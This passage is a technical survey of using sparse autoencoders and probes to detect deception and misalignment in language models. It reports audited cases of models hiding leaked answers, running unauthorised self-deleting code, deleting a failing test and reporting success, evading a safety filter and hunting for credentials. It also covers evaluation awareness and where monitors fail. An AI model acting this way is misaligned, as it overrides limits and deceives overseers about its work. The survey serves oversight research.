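Suppose that one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a detector catches 90% of these cases and raises false alarms on 0.1% of the rest. A million responses contain 100 real cases, of which the detector catches 90. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,900 responses. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90+1{,}000}\approx 8\%.$$

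Catching all 100 cases would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9%. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be real. The detector could still be useful as a first filter, since a slower, more careful check would then have to cover about 1,090 responses instead of a million.

A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at such strict thresholds, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones far too lenient for a rare behaviour. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures that made honest reporting less convenient. Their linear probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of them deceptive. When they set the threshold so that 1% of neutral turns caused a false alarm, the probe caught only 18.9% of the deceptive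 runs. It caught 56.8% at a false-alarm rate of 2% and all of them at 5%. These false-alarm rates are per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm is probably higher.

Zhang and colleagues replayed the agents' transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of the agents' own. Such a probe could detect a conflict between a report and the log before it, but it can't show whether the agent itself represented the report as false.

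### DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a comparison of SAEs and linear probes on a task where they thought SAEs might do better. They expected an ordinary linear probe to learn accidental patterns in its training data, because it can use every direction in the activation. A detector limited to a few meaningful latents would be less able to learn these patterns, so it should work better on new inputs.

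The detectors had to tell whether a user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team disguised some harmful requests with four jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a harmful text contained. The resulting training set had 4,046 examples.

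The final test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets. It included two jailbreaks that were not in the detectors' training data and two new kinds of harmless request. One kind asked the model to repeat a harmful text in capitals, and the other asked it to list synonyms for the text's key words.

On layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training distribution and about 0.999 on the final test. The best single latent could not fit the training examples. Sets of about 20 latents fitted them almost perfectly, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the final test. The team had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

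Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. Such a probe isn't limited to a few latents, so a lower score means the SAE has lost or distorted some of the relevant information. Performance fell by less than 0.002 on the training distribution and by 0.048 on the final test. On the final test, the probe ranked about one pair of prompts in 20 wrongly, compared with about one in 1,000 for a probe on the original activations. Fine-tuning on chat data reduced the final-test drop only to 0.039.

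They could not determine the cause. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own features, in which case even a perfect SAE would not represent it with a small set of latents. The relevant latents could also be missing or distorted. Finally, the SAE may have learned latents for accidental patterns as readily as for harmful intent, in which case training a sparse detector would not favour the right ones.

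However, the SAE contributed to the linear probe's score. In an early version of the two training sets, only Alpaca contained questions, so a latent that responded to question marks was among those that best separated the sets. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have learned these differences and done worse on new prompts.

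After this work, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority. Other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, and the team did not think its own result alone justified the change. It still expected SAEs to help explore unexplained behaviour, and Google released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

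Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked the same question about a much wider range of properties. Their 113 datasets covered tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets and sentences that logically follow from others. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

The study compared SAE detectors based on 16 or 128 latents with five methods applied directly to the activations: logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. It simulated a researcher who picks a method for each dataset using validation data, and measured whether this researcher's test results improved when SAE detectors were among the options. Picking the best SAE detector on the test data would have overstated the SAE's performance.

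With plenty of clean, balanced data, the researcher would choose an SAE detector for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would be slightly lower than without that option. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better in four harder conditions:

- *Scarce data*, with as few as two training examples.
- *Unequal classes*, with positives making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples.
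- *Wrong labels* on up to half of the training examples.
- *A change in the inputs*, such as a new language, on eight datasets.

In the first two conditions, the SAE option gave no meaningful improvement on average. In the other two, validation data would be misleading, so the researchers compared an SAE detector directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both conditions.

In one of the eight shifts, the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English text and in French translations. A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English text but 0.64 on the translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent's label was accurate for English, but the task required a feature that covered both languages.

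The SAE had one clear success, on a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. About a quarter of the labels disagreed with the majority vote of three large language models. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. A latent's direction does not depend on the labels, so errors in the labels can't affect it. But logistic regression had also flagged many of the bad labels, so finding the problem did not require an SAE.

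### Evidence in favour of SAE detectors

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used the whole dictionary instead of a few latents. They summed each latent's values over all the tokens in a text, then set totals above 1 to one and all others to zero. A latent with values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 on three tokens would count as present, because its total is 1.2. A linear classifier then took the resulting list of ones and zeros as input.

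The tests of SAE detectors used Gemma 2 models and covered jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. On toxic text, the SAE detectors had an average F1 of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for probes on the last token's activation. Detectors trained on English worked on other languages, but scored 15–20% lower than detectors trained on the language itself.

Gallifant and colleagues also used latents to predict whether the chat version of Gemma 2 9B would answer factual questions correctly. Latents from the smaller Gemma 2 2B worked nearly as well as the larger model's own, and sometimes better. They see this as a promising way to use small models to oversee large ones. But the small model had read only the question and any accompanying text, so its latents probably indicated how hard the question was, not what was happening inside the larger model.

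In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on a version of GPT-4o. They took each latent's maximum over the text and kept the roughly 1,000 latents whose maxima differed most between the classes. Detection using these latents outperformed probes on the raw activations in tests on harassment, violence, factual errors and sentiment. However, when extra computation is acceptable, they recommend asking the model whether the text contains, say, violence, and then training a linear probe on the activation just before it answers.

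Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the strongest practical case, a detector that the Japanese company Rakuten uses to find personal information in messages to its AI agents. A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message, and the detector uses the latents at each token to decide whether that token is part of a name, address, phone number or email address. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could train the detector only on artificial messages, but it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

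When detecting personal information, ordinary probes lost much more accuracy than SAE probes in moving from artificial to real messages. Attention probes came closer to the SAE probes but still did worse. A smaller language model trained for the task matched the SAE probes at finding exact stretches of personal information and beat them when partial matches counted. The SAE detector reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted Llama 3.1 8B to do the task. The detector also cost 10 to 500 times less to run than large models with similar accuracy.

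*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) introduces the most recent of these detectors, TopicScope. As a model writes, TopicScope assigns each token to one of seven topics, such as legal, financial or customer service. It could show where a billing assistant starts giving legal advice. It takes 150 latents from each of ten layers of Gemma 3 and feeds them to a small network that can also use earlier tokens. Mallagundla and Patel trained it on 7,000 artificial conversations and applied it unchanged to the model's own responses. This is possible because a model computes a token's activation the same way whether it reads the token or writes it.

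On Gemma 3 4B, two of the three network designs scored about the same with latents as with raw activations (96.4% vs 96.3%, and 95.0% vs 94.9%). The third scored lower with latents (95.5% vs 97.5%). The detectors that used latents were smaller, with 1.4–3.6 million weights compared with 7.6–20.7 million for those that used raw activations.

These figures don't count the SAE's weights. Computing 1,500 latents takes another 3.8 million weights, and including them reduces the saving to between 23% and 71%, depending on the design. Mallagundla and Patel also did not compare the latents with other ways of shortening the input, such as principal components. The latents' remaining advantage is that each one has a label, so a researcher can inspect what the detector relies on.

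### Do the baselines explain the disagreement?

The studies differ in what they gave the SAE's competitor to work with:

| Study | What the SAE detector reads | Best competitor on raw activations | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 latents, at one token or at their maximum | Linear probe | Competitor |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 latents at the last token | Best of five methods at the last token | Competitor |
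| Gallifant and colleagues | All latents, added up over tokens | Linear probe at the last token | SAE |
| Tillman and Mossing | About 1,000 latents, at their maximum | Linear probe | SAE |
| Goodfire | All latents at each token | Attention probe | SAE |
| Mallagundla and Patel | 1,500 latents from ten layers | The same network on raw activations | About equal |

In Gallifant and colleagues' comparison, the SAE detector used information from every token, while the baseline used only one. Giving the baseline the maximum of each activation entry across tokens would not make the comparison fair, because single entries of the residual stream have no particular meaning. An attention probe is a better match, since it can learn which tokens matter.

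On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE detectors reading only the last token beat the baselines in 2.2% of cases. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE detectors could use each latent's maximum over all tokens while the baselines still read only the last one, and fell to 8.7% once the baselines included an attention probe. The same change affected the conclusions of Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who had first presented SAE probing in an online post as a promising use for SAEs and later added that their results had become "substantially more negative".

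Weak baselines therefore probably explain much of the SAEs' advantage in some studies, though nobody seems to have repeated Gallifant and colleagues' tests with an attention probe. Mallagundla and Patel's results fit this explanation, since the SAE's accuracy advantage disappeared when both versions used the same network and the same tokens.

The Rakuten result fits this explanation less well, because Goodfire tried several kinds of attention probe. Goodfire suggests other reasons for its result, such as the large difference between artificial and real messages, the amount of Japanese text, and a fairly small dictionary of 32,768 latents, which should split concepts less. On English alone, its SAE probes did not beat ordinary probes. Goodfire built the detector and ran the comparison itself on private data, so an independent test on a similar task would be valuable.

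Some of the negative results may also understate how well SAEs can work. A reader commenting on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected to using one layer for every task. A model may represent a property with a few clean features at one layer and only indirectly at another. At the wrong layer, a linear probe can still combine many weak signals, while a detector limited to 16 latents can't. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probing improved only slightly, well within the noise, across eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024.

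Most of the favourable results concern properties of the text, such as toxicity, topics and phone numbers. A latent that tracks the topic of the text is enough to detect these. Detecting deception by the model is harder, because the same words can be part of a lie, a mistake or a story.

### Deception latents and deception probes

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents labelled as deception fire when a model lies to win a game. The model plays the secret leader of one side, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

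With the Gemma Scope SAEs, latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. One labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably, but it may have been responding to the secret roles in the game, in which case it would also activate on honest answers. In Llama 3.3 70B, the team searched for latents with deception-related labels and turned them down or up one at a time. The model kept lying, although turning down a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

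These failures could come from the labels rather than the dictionaries. In AxBench, using labelled examples to choose latents, instead of relying on the latents' existing labels, greatly improved detection. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried something similar in a second experiment. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading. In plots of all the latents, responses in which the model made the trade formed separate clusters from refusals.

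This is weak evidence of a deception signal. The latents that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "quantity fields in structured data", which fit any response containing a trade order. Making the trade also differs from hiding it. The authors describe their findings as preliminary. They did not train a linear probe on the lies from the game, so the experiment does not show whether a probe would have detected them.

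Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. In 2026, Moustafa and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well on Gemma 2 27B.

For both methods, the larger problem is generalising from one kind of lie to another. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on general examples of lying and tested them on four kinds of lie by Mistral Small 3.1. In one of these, the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.13 on these denials, which means it usually gave honest answers a higher deception score than lies. They also tried a probe that reads the model's activation after a follow-up question about whether its last response was deceptive. At the later layer, its AUROC was 0.12. When they trained the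 same kind of probe on examples of these denials, the AUROC rose to 0.95. The activations did contain a usable signal, but finding it required training on that kind of lie.

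## Finding behaviours that nobody named in advance

A linear probe needs examples of the behaviour it should detect, and the false denials by Mistral Small 3.1 show that examples of a related behaviour may not be enough. Someone auditing a new model often has no examples, because nobody has yet seen what the model does wrong. An SAE learns its latents from unlabelled text, so the auditor can look through all of them for anything unusual and work out afterwards what it represents.

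The strongest case for SAEs is finding behaviours that nobody named in advance, partly because a search doesn't have to be as reliable as a monitor. A monitor has to catch most instances of a behaviour, and it may miss half of them if it relies on a split or absorbed latent. In a search, a latent that fires on a few revealing transcripts can be enough for an auditor to know where to look. SAEs also don't have to outperform probes here, because nobody can train a probe for a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

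### Comparing, ranking and testing

The auditor starts from a contrast, such as a model before and after some training. For each latent, a program averages the values over all the tokens on each side and takes the difference:

$$\Delta_i=\bar z_i^{\,\text{after}}-\bar z_i^{\,\text{before}}.$$

The program ranks the latents by this difference, and the auditor reads the texts that most activate the top-ranked ones. The auditor then steers or ablates those latents to test whether they affect what the model does.

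The ranking of latents depends heavily on which model the auditor uses for comparison. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on insecure Python code, and the model becomes hostile to users. The average activation of a latent for Python rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and that of a latent for villains rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so the Python latent ranks first. If the auditor instead compares the hostile model with one fine-tuned on secure Python code, the Python latent is at 0.9 in both models and drops out of the ranking. The villain latent remains, because it is at 0.4 in the hostile model and 0.1 in the other. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a reference model of this kind, fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain.

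The same SAE also has to be used on the model before and after training. This works only if training has left the model's representations similar enough for the SAE to work equally well on both.

### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad output can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to study what changes inside the model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, or on 6,000 examples of wrong advice about a subject such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

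Wang and colleagues trained the SAE, which had 2.1 million latents, on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations from before the model became a chat assistant. They then applied it to the assistant before and after fine-tuning, compared the latents' average values on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and numbered each latent by its rank in that comparison.

Next, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents. For the 40 that produced the most misalignment, they tried a range of strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They found ten latents that could make the original model misaligned when added and the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted.

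The most effective latent was number 10, which they called "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Several others concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The ten latents ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by increase in activity, so an auditor who read only the nine largest changes would have found none of them.

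Other evidence supports the label "toxic persona". The latent fires on jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak value separated these from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. In a separate experiment without an SAE, the researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was taking on a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other bad habits.

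The latents also helped distinguish kinds of misalignment. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts but did not make it less factually accurate, while steering with a latent for satire made it produce false statements. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active latent for sarcasm in fiction, and they gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

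A latent found this way might also give early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona latent was already clearly more active, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice or 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the misalignment test too, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. But the researchers knew which latent to watch only because they had already found it using openly misaligned models.

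To test how far the search could go without the 44 prompts, they ranked the latents on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so an auditor who read all 100 might well have become suspicious. But the steering step needs a measure of misalignment, and without one the auditor could not have tested which of the 100 mattered.

Wang and colleagues list other reasons why their case was fairly easy. The misaligned answers were frequent and simple to grade. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the misaligned representations were likely to be among the largest changes, and an ordinary SAE still worked on the model afterwards. Even so, they made faster progress with the SAE than with simpler ways of finding directions, and became more optimistic about methods like SAEs.

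### Ranking by attribution

The latents that change most during training may not cause the behaviour of interest, and many audits have no second model to compare with. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) therefore used a single model that sometimes misbehaves. The researchers sampled its answers to the same prompt until they had a good one and a bad one, then looked for latents that made the bad one more likely.

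Comparing activity on the prompt would reveal nothing, because the model computes the prompt's activations before it writes either answer and they are therefore identical. What differs is how a change in those activations would affect the probability of each answer, so the researchers applied gradient attribution to both answers and took the difference. Let $\bar h$ be the average activation over many prompts, and let $g_t^{\text{bad}}$ and $g_t^{\text{good}}$ be the gradients of the model's loss on the two answers (the lower the loss, the more probable the answer). The difference is then the average over the prompt's tokens of

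$$\big((h_t-\bar h)\cdot v_i\big)\,\big((g_t^{\text{good}}-g_t^{\text{bad}})\cdot v_i\big).$$

Suppose the activation lies 2 units further along $v_i$ than average, and moving it one more unit would lower the loss on the bad answer by 0.3 and raise the loss on the good answer by 0.1. The score is then $2\times(0.1+0.3)=0.8$. A latent scores highly only if its direction is unusually strong in the prompt and also favours the bad answer. The formula does not use the encoder, so it can detect a direction even where absorption has kept the latent from firing. A high score therefore does not show that the latent fired.

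The researchers tried this on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second. In each model, they steered with the top 100 latents ranked by attribution and with the top 100 ranked by difference in activity from a well-behaved model. The attribution list contained more latents that could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

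Surprisingly, the same latent ranked first for both models and had the strongest steering effect in each. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. The researchers called it "provocative" because steering with it produces aggressive and often violent rhetoric. Someone who had trained separate probes for misalignment and flattery might have noticed that the two directions were similar, but would have had no text to suggest what they had in common.

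Attribution is better at finding causes, but it needs answers that someone has already judged to be bad, so it explains behaviour that an auditor has noticed. Ranking latents by difference can begin before an auditor notices anything, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect it to find even fewer of the relevant latents after broader training, when a model learns many things at once.

### Comparing transcripts from a training run

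An auditor can also compare sets of transcripts instead of models. One team did this with 1,800 transcripts from a successful and a failed attempt to train an agent to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. The team ran Gemma 3 27B over the transcripts with a public dictionary of 262,000 latents, kept the 250 most active latents on each token, and looked only at text the agent wrote. They ranked the latents by how consistently their total activity rose or fell over 25 batches of training. Since the same fixed model processed every transcript, the latents describe what the agent wrote and are not direct evidence of its internal state.

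Single latents were often too noisy to be informative, so a language model combined related ones into broader hypotheses. One was that the agent, which was playing France, increasingly took on the role of Napoleon. Another was that it sent more and more duplicate messages, which a plain text search confirmed. Duplicates were an easy way to raise its score because it received a small reward for every message. The agent also repeated its diary entries more often, although it got no reward for those.

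The team tested the hypotheses by asking language models to tell early passages from late ones, with and without each hypothesis as a hint. Of the hypotheses based on groups of latents, 90% significantly improved the guesses, compared with 45% of those based on single latents and 21% of those from a language model that had summarised the transcripts. The summaries did reveal things that the latents didn't, such as bugs in the game software. The hypotheses helped people less than they helped the language models. In a study with 25 participants, some of the SAE hypotheses and most of those from the summaries made guesses worse.

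### Rule-breaking in Claude Mythos Preview

A system card is a developer's report, published when it announces a model, on what the model can do and how safe it seems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a leading model, was published in April and describes an audit that used latents heavily. The SAE read one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic trained it on a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant.

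Most of the latents Anthropic monitored represented concepts chosen in advance, including deception, distress, awareness of being evaluated and reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means). An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for each concept, and Anthropic used these to find matching latents. The researchers added others they had noticed while studying individual transcripts. The search was open-ended mainly in that nobody had specified which episodes would activate these latents.

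At intervals during post-training, the researchers sampled transcripts and recorded each latent's maximum value. They flagged a transcript if a latent's maximum was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed clusters in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying clusters that remained.

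In one flagged episode, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt and shame over wrongdoing fired as it considered emptying them. This was a valid solution, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as wrong to violate.

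The researchers also examined a few cases in which early versions of the model hid what they had done. In one, the instructions barred the model from reading database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing something else, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted this answer without disclosing the leak. It also widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious, reasoning in writing that the range should be "tight but not implausibly tight".

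No worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the leak was an accident. Latents for cheating and for having privileged information fired once the answer appeared, and latents for avoiding suspicion fired while the model chose the margin of error. The written reasoning already revealed the concealment, so the latents mainly added evidence about the search.

The latents added more information in a second case. The model found a way to run code with permissions it was not supposed to have, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave the plausible reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But latents for strategic manipulation fired during the clean-up, and one for concealed or deceptive actions had fired earlier, on the line that activated the code.

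In a third case, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script, so the model left a place for the user to add it later. Latents for evasion, secrecy and breaking policy fired, although the text mentioned none of these. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words, and its descriptions suggested that the original model represented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked that the model was getting around a check, but not whether it represented this as wrong.

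In one session, an early version of the model needed credentials that it didn't have, and searched another program's memory for them while a latent for unsafe and risky code was active. Surprisingly, strengthening this latent through steering made the model search less often, because it more often refused the task as unsafe. Weakening the latent also reduced the searching, but the model then continued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it, and that the judgement determines the model's behaviour when the latent is strong enough. A procedure like the one for GPT-4o, which keeps only latents that increase misbehaviour when strengthened, could therefore discard a latent that is useful for monitoring.

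Anthropic also compared the model before and after post-training, which is much longer and more varied than the fine-tuning in the GPT-4o study. The researchers found no clear relation between how much a latent's activity changed and how strongly it affected behaviour, and the effects of individual latents often changed during training. Ranking latents by how much their activity changed may therefore work much less well for a full training process than for a narrow fine-tune. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases was enough to find examples that had reinforced the bad behaviour.

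### Unspoken awareness of being tested

In the same audit, the researchers looked for signs that Mythos Preview represented its situation as a test without saying so. Their main evidence came from the activation verbalizer rather than from latents. They applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns in simulated audits and had a language model check the descriptions for references to testing. They found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. They found it in only seven of about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own everyday use of the model. A probe built from contrasting prompts agreed only weakly with these results.

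To test whether this awareness mattered, they steered an early version of the model away from three directions related to testing and monitoring, which were also built from contrasting prompts. The model then cooperated more with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. As a control, they steered with unrelated directions, which had little effect.

In one training episode, the SAE missed the model's awareness of being graded, which is closely related to awareness of being tested. The model had instructions to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. A latent for knowingly breaking rules fired during the deletion, but no latent indicated that the model was representing how a grader would react. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader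 on about 10% of the tokens. Anthropic was inclined to trust these references because they recurred so often, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant latent. The researchers did not test whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported a more systematic but unsuccessful attempt to measure grader awareness with SAEs. Anthropic suggests that the SAEs may have lacked suitable latents, or that its way of interpreting latents was inadequate, and that either problem could arise because grader awareness combines several simpler concepts. Training the SAEs on more relevant text, or using such text to interpret their latents, might help.

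For Mythos 5, Anthropic did most of this work with tools other than sparse autoencoders. Linear probes checked every transcript during most of post-training. An investigating model then studied the flagged transcripts, mainly with a natural language autoencoder, which also describes activations in words. Some findings were unexpected. For example, a probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had found the finished solution to its coding task in the project's history, used it, and did not mention this in its final report. A probe trained to detect one thing can therefore lead an auditor to another, which somewhat weakens the argument that only an unlabelled dictionary can reveal behaviours nobody named in advance.

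The section on model internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, relies on a natural language autoencoder and reports no SAE results. One of its examples closely resembles an agent that falsely reports having run its tests. In a chat where it had no way to run code, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent for a game and claimed that one strategy had won decisively in its trials. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations referred to an invented account of an experiment.

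In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools found evaluation awareness connected to a concrete choice by the model, according to a figure quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

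SAEs were central to the audit of Mythos Preview but had only a minor role in the published audits of the next two Mythos models. One reason for the change is the failure on grader awareness, the kind of state that an auditor would most like to find.

### Labels that look suspicious after the fact

An auditor who searches a large dictionary will find sinister labels whatever the model is doing. If 1% of the labels would look sinister to the auditor, the top 100 latents would include at least one of them 63% of the time, even if the ranking were random. Flagging transcripts also produces false alarms. If each latent's threshold flags 1% of ordinary transcripts, an audit using 50 latents that fire independently would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts.

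Choosing a label can introduce further error. The texts that most strongly activate the "provocative" latent are long political arguments, but its name comes mainly from how steering it changes the model's output. An auditor who suspected political bias could have named it after those arguments and considered the suspicion confirmed.

Steering partly addresses this, provided the auditor also steers with random latents for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did this, and many of their top latents had effects well outside the random range. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reduces the risk earlier, by using the harmless reference model and prioritising latents that rank highly in several domains. But it ends by choosing latents by hand from their descriptions, so suggestive labels can again influence the result. An auditor could guard against this by mixing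 random latents into the list and asking someone who doesn't know which are which to pick out the suspicious ones.

A stricter check is to fix the direction before the bad behaviour exists. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts its persona directions before training any misaligned model, then tests them against the same number of random directions. The outcome cannot have influenced the choice of directions, so an effect is better evidence that the cause was present before that training.

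These checks don't establish what a latent's activation meant in a single episode, such as when the guilt latent fired as Mythos Preview considered emptying the files. To find out, an auditor could look at similar episodes, including ones where a user asks the model to empty a file or a missing tool forces it into a harmless workaround. If the latent fires just as strongly in those, its firing is poor evidence that the model represented its action as wrong.

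## The cost of running a dictionary and keeping it valid

In its audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran an SAE over samples of transcripts. A monitor for a deployed model would have to process every token, and the compute it needs depends mainly on how many latents it calculates. It would also have to keep working after the developer updates the model or people start using it for new tasks.

### Reading every latent

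A monitor needs only the SAE's encoder, because it has no use for the reconstruction. In a dictionary of 262,144 latents for Gemma 3 27B, each latent has an encoder direction of 5,376 numbers, and each number takes one multiplication and one addition per token:

$$2\times262{,}144\times5{,}376\approx2.8\text{ billion operations.}$$

The model takes about 54 billion operations per token, so one dictionary adds about 5%. Dictionaries at all 62 layers would add about 175 billion operations, more than three times the model's own compute. At two bytes per number, one encoder takes up 2.8 GB of memory and 62 take up 175 GB, compared with 54 GB for the model.

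Narrower dictionaries reduce this overhead. McDougall and colleagues recommend about 262,000 or 65,000 latents for most uses, and the smaller size adds only 1.3% at one layer. Reading all 62 layers with 16,384 latents per layer would add about 20%.

Running the encoder less often also saves compute. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages the residual stream over each conversation turn and gives the SAE only the average. In its training data, 266 million tokens became 1.58 million turns, or about 170 tokens per turn. At that length, a full dictionary for Gemma 3 27B would add about 0.03% to the model's compute. But averaging dilutes brief signals, so a feature present on only one word of a long report would probably be too weak to activate a latent. The reading also comes too late to stop the model mid-turn.

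### Reading only a few latents

In a JumpReLU SAE, such as those in Gemma Scope 2, whether a latent fires depends only on its own direction, offset and threshold, not on the other latents. A monitor that uses 50 latents can therefore skip computing the other 262,094. Each latent takes about 11,000 operations, the same as a linear probe, and all 50 together take about 0.001% of the model's compute. This independence also makes small detectors such as TopicScope possible.

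The shortcut doesn't work for TopK SAEs, because whether one latent fires depends on the inputs to all the others. A latent with an input of 2.0 fires if the $k$-th largest input on that token is 1.8, but not if it is 2.2, and finding the $k$-th largest requires computing every latent's input. BatchTopK SAEs avoid the problem by switching to a fixed threshold after training. A researcher could apply a fixed threshold to a TopK SAE too, but its latents would then fire on somewhat different tokens, so the researcher would need to test their labels again.

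Monitoring only chosen latents gives up the chance to notice something unexpected. The "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o was one of 2.1 million, and nobody would have chosen it for monitoring before the search that found it. Linear probes are a direct alternative to this kind of monitor, since they take as little compute to run and don't require training an SAE. The monitor also can't calculate the reconstruction error, which might reveal that the dictionary no longer fits the model.

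A reasonable compromise is to read the chosen latents on every token and the full dictionary on a sample of tokens. Reading one full dictionary on 1% of tokens would add about 0.05% to the model's compute.

### Why dictionaries go out of date

Suppose a latent fires only when its input exceeds 1.7, and the feature it tracks has strength 2 and points exactly along the latent's encoder direction. If further training turns the feature's direction by 20 degrees, the latent's input falls to $2\cos20^\circ\approx1.88$ and it still fires. If the direction turns by 35 degrees, the input falls to about 1.64 and the latent stops firing, although the model represents the feature as strongly as before. Another feature may also turn towards the latent's encoder direction and activate the latent, making its label wrong.

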